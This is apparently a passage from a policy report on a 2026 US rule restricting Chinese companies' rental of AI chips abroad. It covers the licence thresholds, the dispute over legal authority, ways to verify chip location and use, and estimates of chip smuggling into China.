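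It is less clear whether BIS will also add up the compute rented by different customers. Its summary refers to compute for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese tenants each rent 100 H100s in one building, each is far below the threshold, but their combined total is above it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest, and names aggregation as one of the main subjects for public comments.

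Under US export law, a supplier "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, so deliberate ignorance is a poor defence. The supplier must ask whether the data centre's customers are restricted companies, and the National Law Review reports that BIS expects the supplier to keep records of the data centre's customer checks. BIS can also tell a supplier directly that a particular shipment needs a licence.

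The law firms differ on how a data centre's refusal to answer affects the supplier. Katten tells suppliers that they are then presumed to know of a prohibited use. The National Law Review calls the refusal a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping, and Jones Day calls it a warning sign. The two accounts have nearly the same effect. A supplier may be able to resolve its doubts in another way, but if it ships without doing so, it should expect BIS to treat it as having known of the prohibited use.

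A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient that later serving restricted companies above the threshold would require one. If the data centre then takes on such a tenant, its owner or operator must apply for the licence. These requirements still apply if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. US export rules often ignore a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster explains that this allowance does not apply here.

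Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Counting from 19 November 2026, the deadline is 17 February 2027. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reported that all the requirements would start after 90 days, but BIS's text makes the rule effective on publication and gives the 90 days only to these operators. Shipments already in transit got 30 days.

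Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. An operator might ask, for example, whether an existing customer that doubles its rental in December qualifies. The operator must also have the licence by the deadline, so it could apply promptly and still miss the deadline if BIS is slow. A qualifying tenant that began a 90-day training run on the day the rule took effect could finish it without a licence.

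BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it did not think they posed the same threat. The exemption could leave a lot of hardware outside the licence requirement. A retailer that rented 5,000 H100s for recommendations could use them to train a model with about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The retailer would then lose the exemption, but BIS could enforce this only if someone noticed the change.

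The rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The licence applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and BIS's summary refers to overseas data centres. The 2024 proposal would have covered such rentals.

### Who is above the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives the number of chips:

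12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A rental crosses the threshold at 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA, relaying a TechCrunch report, puts the number at about 750. A rental of H200s also crosses the threshold at 758 chips, while a chip with three times the H100's TPP would reach it at 253.

At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, less than a quarter of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The rule thus covers rentals much smaller than a leading developer's training cluster. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a tenant reaches the rule's threshold by spending about $3.3 million over 90 days, which a well-funded start-up or a university consortium could afford.

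Aggregate TPP measures how fast the rented chips can run, not the total computation they perform, so the length of the rental does not affect the licence. The table assumes a Chinese tenant, a single data centre and chips running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Total FLOP | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 H100s for 90 days | 12.0 million (just under) | 2.3 × 10^24 | No |
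| 757 H100s for a year | 12.0 million (just under) | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| 10,000 H100s for a week | 158 million | 2.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 3,250 H100s for 90 days | 51 million | 10^25 | Yes |
| 32,500 H100s for 90 days | 515 million | 10^26 | Yes |

The tenant in the second row needs no licence, although it does four times as much computing as the one in the third. With 8-bit numbers, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over six months. A developer that wants to train quickly is therefore more likely to need a licence than one willing to train slowly. But a run of 10^26 FLOP on 757 H100s would take more than ten years at 16 bits, so a tenant that wants to train at that scale has to cross the threshold or split the work among unconnected providers.

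The threshold also applies to tenants that train nothing. BIS wrote the rule to cover running advanced models as well as training them, and outside the recommender exemption, the need for a licence depends on the amount of compute. A Chinese company that serves a chatbot to customers in Indonesia from 1,000 rented H100s needs a licence. Licence applications will therefore cover both training and other work, and BIS will have to ask what each tenant plans to run to tell them apart. Below the threshold, the data centre should still hold its customers' details, but it needs no licence, so it won't be giving BIS those details in an application.

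In the same month, Nvidia told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet that term while renting 4,900 of them to one Chinese developer, more than six times the BIS threshold. A limit on the share of business restrains small operators more than large ones, which have the clusters that big training runs need.

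### Licences for five countries, and the case of the UAE

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the new rules came days after Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

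Chips going to companies with US headquarters, or to their subsidiaries, are exempt from this country licence if someone reports them every month. Katten puts the duty to report on the recipient, while Morrison Foerster puts it on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. Both can be right when one company is both recipient and reexporter, as when an American cloud company moves its own servers from Singapore to Thailand. The exemption does not cover the tenant test, so if the same company rents 758 H100s in Thailand to a Chinese developer, that use still needs a licence.

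Law firms also disagree about the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists it as a sixth destination with a new licence requirement and an exception for preapproved companies, but BIS's summary names only five. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule restored older licence requirements for three groups of countries, which probably explains the difference. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) includes the UAE in those groups. The requirement is formally new because it replaces the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, but it leaves the UAE arrangements of July 2026 in place.

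The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export system. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

This pressure could lead to more monitoring than the licences do. Shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Unlike BIS, Malaysia's government can send inspectors into a data centre in Johor without anyone's permission. But the minister only announced the requirement, and it is unclear whether Malaysia would share the figures with Washington.

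### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale says the new rule appears to be an attempt to also regulate a service, the renting out of computing power by foreign companies. BIS can reply that it is still controlling the chip, because it has long required licences for goods bound for certain uses, such as weapons programmes, and using chips to serve a restricted company is now one of those uses.

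That reply is fairly strong for new shipments, where an exporter sends a chip abroad knowing who will use it. It is weaker for chips that a data centre installed years ago. When the operator signs a Chinese tenant, the chip does not move or change owners, so BIS has to treat the change of customer as a change in the chip's use. Yet BIS said in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that the tenant receives no item.

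BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, makes its position harder to defend. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Michael Lawler, told the House that physical export controls did not apply to such access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, which Li (2026) described as an overwhelming majority in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. But the bill had not become law when the rule came out, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

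Opponents will find it hard to get a court to decide the question, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency's rules. The first test in court may therefore come when a company contests a BIS penalty.

The sharpest criticism is of BIS's claim that the words "for an entity" have covered these rentals since 2023. That would mean many data centres in Southeast Asia have been breaking US law for three years. The National Law Review mocks this as a prohibition that nobody could see. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims contestable, and Legal 500's article states that US controls did not bar such rentals before the new rule. BIS itself describes the control in the preamble as "a logical extension of existing controls", which seems inconsistent with its claim that the rentals were already prohibited.

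Six months earlier, in its guidance of 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) had also told bona fide data-centre operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips "until further notice". This assurance applied only to operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the export regulations, which would exclude those who most needed it if BIS is right about the rentals.

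BIS's claim that past rentals were violations may do real harm to efforts to observe training. An operator that applies for a licence by 17 February has to tell BIS about a Chinese tenant it already serves, which gives BIS evidence of what it considers a violation. Morrison Foerster advises companies to assess their enforcement risk. Some may decide it is safer to end the rental quietly, and the tenant would then look for compute elsewhere. BIS could make this less likely by promising not to penalise past rentals that operators declare before the deadline.

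## Checking that the terms are kept

BIS gets most of its information about licensed chips from exporters and data centres, both of which earn money from those chips. To verify their reports, BIS or someone acting for it has to check where the chips are, who uses them or what they compute.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten checks that could start within about a year. They rate a check highly effective if even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would find it hard to evade. A medium rating means that a sophisticated buyer could evade it, and a low rating means that a moderately resourced buyer could. The ratings are their judgement, not test results, and Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost of only one check.

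| Check | What a pass establishes | Effectiveness | Access needed | In use already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | The papers match the licence | Low | Not invasive | In similar form |
| On-site inspection | The listed chips are in the building that day | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Fixed cameras | The chips in view are in place | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | In similar form |
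| Video tour directed by an auditor | The chips shown are in the building that day | Medium | Relatively invasive | In similar form |
| Random return of named chips | The chip was within a day or two's shipping | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Signal timing | The chip is within some distance of a known server | High | Not invasive | No |
| Enhanced KYC checks | Who owns and runs the buyer before the sale | Medium | Not invasive | Yes |
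| Audits of KYC checks | The exporter did its checks | Medium | Not invasive | In similar form |
| Comparison with the customer's business | The declared use is plausible | Low | Not invasive | In similar form |
| Audit of allotted compute | How much compute each customer had | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |

### Where the chips are

A document check compares the licence, invoice, carrier's tracking data and warehouse receipts for a random sample of chips to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations match. This works best for direct sales. Nvidia also sells through server builders and distributors, and the distributors supply many small resellers around the world. BIS may not be able to get those resellers' records without a foreign government's help. Documents can also be false. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use this check mainly to confirm that US companies and their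 subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

Shipping and payment records have still helped prosecutors. In the smuggling cases that Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) describe in *5G CATS*, investigators used these records to reconstruct the chips' route, but only months or years later, long after a 90-day training run would have ended.

An inspector can find out sooner by visiting the data centre and comparing the chips' serial numbers with a list of what should be there. BIS does not always have such a list. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips an exporter has shipped over time, but not how many a site holds now. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though the abolished Data Center Validated End User programme did.

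A 2026 indictment shows how an inspection might fail. Federal prosecutors in New York accused three men affiliated with Super Micro, a US server maker, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, after the real servers had gone to China, the men allegedly staged non-working replicas for an inspection, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

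If the allegations are true, an inspector who read labels and counted boxes could have passed a building that contained no working chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm that equipment works, look for tampered labels and check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance. A stronger test is to switch on a sample of chips and use attestation, in which each chip proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key. The case concerns evasion of what was in effect a ban on sales to China. A Chinese company with a licence for its own data centre would have less reason to fake the site, though it might still want to move chips to a user its licence excludes.

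Inspectors don't have to test every chip. If they choose chips at random from a large group,

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If 5% of the chips are missing, a check of 60 will detect at least one missing chip with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The probability is about the same at a site with 5,000 chips as at one with 50,000, because both are much larger than the sample. If only 1% are missing, 60 checks succeed just 45% of the time, and inspectors need 299 to reach 95%.

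An operator could train a model of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with 3,250 H100s. If that many disappeared from a fleet of 100,000, 3.25% of the chips would be missing, and inspectors would probably discover this with 91 checks. They would need 921 checks if the same number disappeared from a million chips spread over many owners.

These figures hold only if inspectors draw serial numbers from a complete list before they arrive. If they pick from the racks on the day, they can pick only chips that are there, so they won't find out that others are missing. The figures also depend on inspectors recognising dummy chips. If they notice only one dummy in ten, the chance of detecting at least one missing chip with 60 checks and 5% missing falls from 95% to 26%.

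#### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also check a chip's location without visiting the site. It would name chips by serial number and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would confirm each chip's identity and return the chip. An owner that missed the deadline would face an investigation or an inspection.

Removing a few chips should not disrupt a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre. The centre replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. Recalling one chip in a thousand each year would raise that rate by less than a quarter. If 3,250 chips had gone missing, the chance that the year's recalls would include at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999^3250, or about 96%.

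BIS would need a central register of chips and their owners, which would be hard to keep current after resales abroad. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A returned chip was probably in the right country, but its return doesn't show whether it came from the licensed building or who had been using it.

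#### Watching by video

Inspecting a site by video costs less than sending auditors there. The operator can install fixed cameras, or its staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor tells them where to go and which servers to open. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings designed to reveal tampering.

The main weakness of video tours is that AI can now generate convincing live footage. Auditors can make faking harder by requiring cameras that cryptographically sign their recordings and by making unpredictable requests during the tour. Auditors still see only the rooms that the operator shows them, so Avellar and Grunewald treat video as a supplement to in-person visits.

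#### Timing a signal

A server at a known location can send a chip a random number, which the chip signs with its built-in key and returns. Since light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply after 1 millisecond means the chip is within about 100 km of the server. Hong Kong is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. A reply in 5 milliseconds would rule Hong Kong out. Slow replies are harder to interpret, because a nearby chip on a congested network can take as long to answer as a distant one.

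The verifier also has to accept slow replies to avoid accusing honest owners. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each millisecond of tolerance adds about 100 km of uncertainty. Their simulation of ordinary 5G required a tolerance of 39 milliseconds, or about 3,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong. Their design puts a 5G radio in the same package as the chip and reduces the uncertainty to about 260 km, but they have tested it only in simulation.

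Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a licensed data centre or a different one in the same city. It might not even be enough to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

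Avellar and Grunewald give costs only for the timing check. They cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. For a million chips, running the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year.

The method works only after the owner has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. A chip that never responds might be broken, offline or in another country. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use timing to screen chips continuously and send inspectors when something looks wrong. They rate the method's effectiveness as high, which seems generous, since they acknowledge that a capable adversary could distort the measurements, and the prototype on Nvidia's H100 was rudimentary.

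### Who the customer is

Most exporters already collect a customer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliates and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have them also collect the customer's full ownership structure, its directors and large shareholders, its intended use and the address of each facility. The exporter would then compare these names with US lists of restricted organisations, probably using commercial software that searches company records. The software may find nothing on a new shell company or one with a complicated ownership structure.

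These checks also happen before the sale. A genuine Singapore company could pass in March and rent its chips to a developer in Shanghai in June. To notice the change, someone would later have to run the same check on the company's tenants.

An audit of KYC checks tests whether the exporter carried them out and did not avoid learning inconvenient facts. BIS could automate part of this by comparing shipment records with the customer reports that exporters file. The comparison would flag a buyer that received thousands of chips but had no report, but auditors would still have to re-check a sample of reports themselves to find any that were complete but false.

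Such audits would fill a gap in the January 2026 chip rule. The rule requires the exporter to give BIS the Chinese customer's KYC procedures, but these describe only what the customer has promised to do. An auditor could check whether the customer keeps that promise by opening 60 tenant files at random, and the sampling formula above would apply.

### What the customer computes

The least intrusive check on how chips are used compares a customer's declared purpose with its public accounts and business registration. It would raise questions about a small biology laboratory that ordered thousands of chips. It reveals little about large AI developers, whose training matters most, because they can truthfully declare that they will train AI models, and their accounts do not show how large the models are or what they can do.

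Cloud providers can supply more detail. In an audit of allotted compute, the provider would calculate each customer's total FLOP in the same way as for a training run, using the chip counts and hours in its allocation logs and bills. It may not know what share of peak speed the customer achieved, but for 1,000 H100s over 90 days, assuming 30% to 50% gives 2.3 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That estimate is accurate enough to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP on those chips at 16-bit precision.

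Avellar and Grunewald designed this audit before the remote access rule, for limits that BIS might set later. The audit can now be used to check compliance with the rule, but the calculation is different because the rule's threshold depends on how much computing power a customer has at one time. An auditor would look in the allocation logs for the largest number of chips that each restricted company held at once.

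A customer could still be below the threshold at each of several providers but well above it in total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. Providers may resist sharing customer details with competitors, so BIS or an auditor would probably have to hold the combined records.

Neither calculation separates training from other work. Software can estimate whether a job is training from signs such as power use, network traffic and memory activity, and the classifiers that Ansari reviews reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if large training runs were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about every kind of job. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flagged job in six would be training.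 A flag could help an auditor decide which customers to question, but would not prove a breach. Ansari adds that accuracy falls when developers spread training across providers.

### Counting operations on the chip

Chips could provide more direct evidence by measuring their own work. Ansari describes three approaches:

- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts operations, memory accesses and data transfers. This is the cheapest option, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.
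- **Small security blocks spread across the chip.** Each would subtract from an allowance as the chip worked and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.
- **A separate processor in a sealed enclosure.** It would monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Engineers could protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of blocks, but a single flaw could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

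A reliable counter would let an auditor add up the operations in a training run without depending on the cloud provider's logs. The counter alone would not show whether 10^25 operations went into a language model or a shopping recommender, and the remote access rule treats the two differently.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If work began in January 2027, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Millions of older chips without counters would still be in use. Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper-evident hardware, which shows when someone has interfered with it, because no chip can withstand every attack by a state.

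Nvidia objects to some of these mechanisms on security grounds. In August 2025 it said its chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, because they would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a serious objection to any mechanism that can stop a chip remotely, since a hacker who took control of it could shut down a hospital's servers or a competitor's training run.

Such a mechanism could also stop honest customers by accident. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, a chip may compute only while it holds a short-lived permit, which it renews by passing a location check. About one in a thousand replies from compliant chips arrives too late. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, about ten would therefore fail each round of checks, and they could delay the rest because chips in a training run continually exchange results. The design limits the disruption by suspending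 a chip until its next successful check instead of disabling it permanently.

The objection is weaker against mechanisms that only report, because a chip can sign a message about its location or operation count without accepting any command to stop. A publicly documented reporting function is also not a secret backdoor.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also suggest that governments could use open-source security designs and have experts from rival countries review them together, with the designers justifying every choice. Another option is to fit two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. They accept that reviewers could still miss a deliberate weakness, especially in a chip's physical defences.

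A government can also enforce its terms without a remote switch for disabling chips. If the chips only send reports, it can still respond to a breach by suspending further deliveries, and hackers have much less to exploit than they would with a remote switch.

### Who would do the checking

BIS has the legal authority to do much of this work but not the resources. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year. Avellar and Grunewald argue that even this would not be enough, and describe the agency's technology as outdated. They propose an online platform that would collect companies' documents and use language models to review them, so that BIS staff could concentrate on suspicious cases.

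Inspecting the largest clusters might not take many people. Teams of two spending a week at each of 100 sites twice a year would need 400 working weeks, or about nine full-time inspectors. Getting permission to enter would often be harder than finding the staff. Customer checks could take more people, because thousands of resellers and tenants may each need one.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the checking. No such system exists for chip exports. The January 2026 chip rule does require outside laboratories to test chips before shipment, so the government has already accepted private checks in one part of the process.

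Private auditors would have a conflict of interest if the companies they audited chose and paid them. An auditor that reported many breaches could lose clients to a more lenient competitor. The January 2026 rule bars its laboratories from having any financial stake in a sale beyond their fee, but the hope of repeat business can still influence a report.

BIS could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that all exporters pay into. It could also re-check some reports at random. If it re-checked 10% of them, an auditor that filed 20 false reports would have an 88% chance of having at least one re-checked. The auditor might then care more about keeping its accreditation than about keeping a client.

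Exporters are the third group that could check compliance. They know their products and customers best, and they can refuse to sell to a buyer who will not cooperate. But they also have the most to lose from finding a breach.

### Nvidia's location software

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia, rather than BIS, set this requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the free tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are where they should be.

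In 2025, Nvidia introduced an optional tool for customers who wanted to monitor their own hardware. The operator installs a program on its servers that sends data about the chips to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware notes that the software can only monitor chips, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled one.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how the software will establish location during BIS audits. It also says the tool supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which would leave out the H100 and also the H200, which BIS opened to licensing for China. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing to comply.

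Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the operator controls the program and can disable or remove it. It could still be useful if Nvidia keeps a list of the chips that should be reporting and investigates any that are not. Outsiders cannot tell from the number of GPUs it covers how often it would detect a diversion.

### The Chip Security Act

A law may soon require some form of check on every advanced AI chip that leaves the United States. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

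The Chip Security Act is likely to become law but is not yet in force. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to agree to include it in the final defence bill. Negotiators had not yet released that bill, and Congress still had to pass it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

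The act, often described as a chip-tracking law, would let the Commerce Department choose the method. The options include facility inspections, company statements and location signals from chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The method must show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern. This requirement doesn't cover customers who rent the chips remotely or what they use them for.

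The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Representative Bill Foster's original proposal allowed six months for regulations, as Reuters reported. If the president signs the defence bill in December 2026, exporters might have no new duty until December 2027.

The text also describes the inspections as "periodic". Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this word does not require them to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, given what prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, but the Commerce Department could require unannounced visits in its regulations.

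In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, points to working prototypes on H100s. It also argues that the industry is asking for the impossible by demanding proof at global scale before anyone may deploy the technology. Google already tracks its own AI chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. These examples make it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but they do not show how well the checks would work against an owner who wants to hide a chip.

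## Estimating how much training moves to smuggled or rented chips

Audits and monitoring cover only the buyers who accept them. A buyer who dislikes the terms can buy smuggled chips, rent computing power from a data centre abroad, find another supplier, or train less.

### The buyer's choice

A condition adds to what a chip costs its buyer. Inspections take staff time, customer checks expose business relationships, and a usage report may tell a rival government what a company is working on. A buyer has reason to leave when

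cost of the condition > extra price elsewhere + expected loss from seizure or prosecution + cost of delay + value of the scale given up

Smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The markup varies widely between deals. One dealer sold chips worth about $50 million at the maker's prices for $103 million, while another sold $180 million worth for $230 million, a markup of 28%. One of Epoch AI's cases implies that the maker charges $25,000 for an H100. At that price, 10,000 H100s would cost $250 million from the maker and $375 million to $500 million from smugglers.

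Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that checking the location of those 10,000 chips by signal timing would cost at most $125,000 a year. Buyers would not pay smugglers an extra $125 million to avoid that cost. If audits drive buyers away, it is probably because they worry about what an auditor might find or pass on, or expect the terms to tighten once they depend on the chips.

The black-market prices were observed under an export ban, when many buyers had no lawful way to get the same chips. If exports were instead allowed with audit and monitoring conditions, smugglers would have to compete with lawful sellers, so the black-market premium would probably be smaller.

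The legal risk falls mostly on the people who move the chips. According to Epoch AI, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. A company in Shenzhen that buys from a local dealer therefore has less to fear than the dealer's supplier in Malaysia.

Smuggled chips are harder to buy in large numbers. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A start-up that needs 300 chips can therefore buy them outside the lawful market fairly easily, but a developer that wants 32,500 linked H100s would have to combine many such orders and find a building with enough power for them.

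### A worked example

Two quantities determine how much training a condition moves to unmonitored sites. The leaving share is the fraction of compute that leaves monitored sites because of the condition. The rebuilt share is the fraction of that lost compute that buyers replace at unmonitored sites.

unseen compute = total × leaving share × rebuilt share

Suppose, purely hypothetically, that buyers would have installed 100,000 H100s at monitored sites, but a new condition keeps 20% of those chips away. If buyers replace half of the lost chips with unmonitored ones, 80,000 chips remain monitored, 10,000 run unmonitored, and buyers do without the other 10,000. At the rates used earlier, the unmonitored chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, three times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

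That total matters only if one developer can use all the chips together. The table compares ways of arranging the unseen chips.

| Leaving share | Rebuilt share | Unseen H100s | Arrangement | Largest run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10,000 | One cluster | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 20% | 50% | 10,000 | Ten separate clusters of 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 20% | 50% | 10,000 | Fifty separate clusters of 200 | 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
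| 5% | 80% | 4,000 | One cluster | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

In the last row, the condition drives away a quarter as much compute as in the second, but the largest unmonitored training run is four times as large. A government worried about large training runs should therefore prefer the second row, even though it leaves more chips unmonitored. Training for longer narrows the gap somewhat. For example, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little under ten months.

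The example leaves out buyers who accept the terms and then cheat. Some of the 80,000 "visible" chips might be at the right address but doing work that isn't reported to the auditor, so the visible total depends on how good the checks are as well as on how many buyers stay.

A complete ban that worked at the border would push the leaving share to 100%, so estimates of smuggling into China are mostly useful for estimating the rebuilt share. If China would have bought 3 million H100s without the controls and smugglers delivered 660,000, the rebuilt share would be 22%. It would be 11% if China would have bought 6 million. Any estimate of the share is partly a guess because nobody can observe what China would have bought.

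The share of displaced training that moves to smuggled or rented chips could also be higher under an inspection condition than under a ban. A ban cuts off every buyer, including many who would never deal with a smuggler. The few who refuse an inspection clause are likely to be those who most want secrecy and are most willing to pay for it.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The newest estimate, which is also the hardest to check, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China by December 2026. It comes from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for roughly a million H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the total compute could be larger.

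Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the average in Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case. Customs records can also differ because two countries value goods differently or record different origins for a shipment, which is presumably why Juniewicz calls the gap "consistent with" smuggling.

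Researchers who count only documented shipments find far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that traces illicit networks, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months. C4ADS considers these counts almost certainly too low, but they do show that part of the trade consists of very small lots, which would be of little use for a large training run.

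Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate has the best-documented method. Its median for the compute smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's total compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, measured here by 8-bit speed. Epoch AI used two approaches to reach the figure and calculated the range by randomly sampling each uncertain input thousands of times.

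One approach starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half the alleged compute arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the estimate is 564,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this approach. A detection rate of 10% raises the estimate to 1.4 million, and a rate of 80% lowers it to 176,000. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, and Epoch AI had to set its central value of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

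The other approach multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypass dealers, its median estimate was 700,000 chips.

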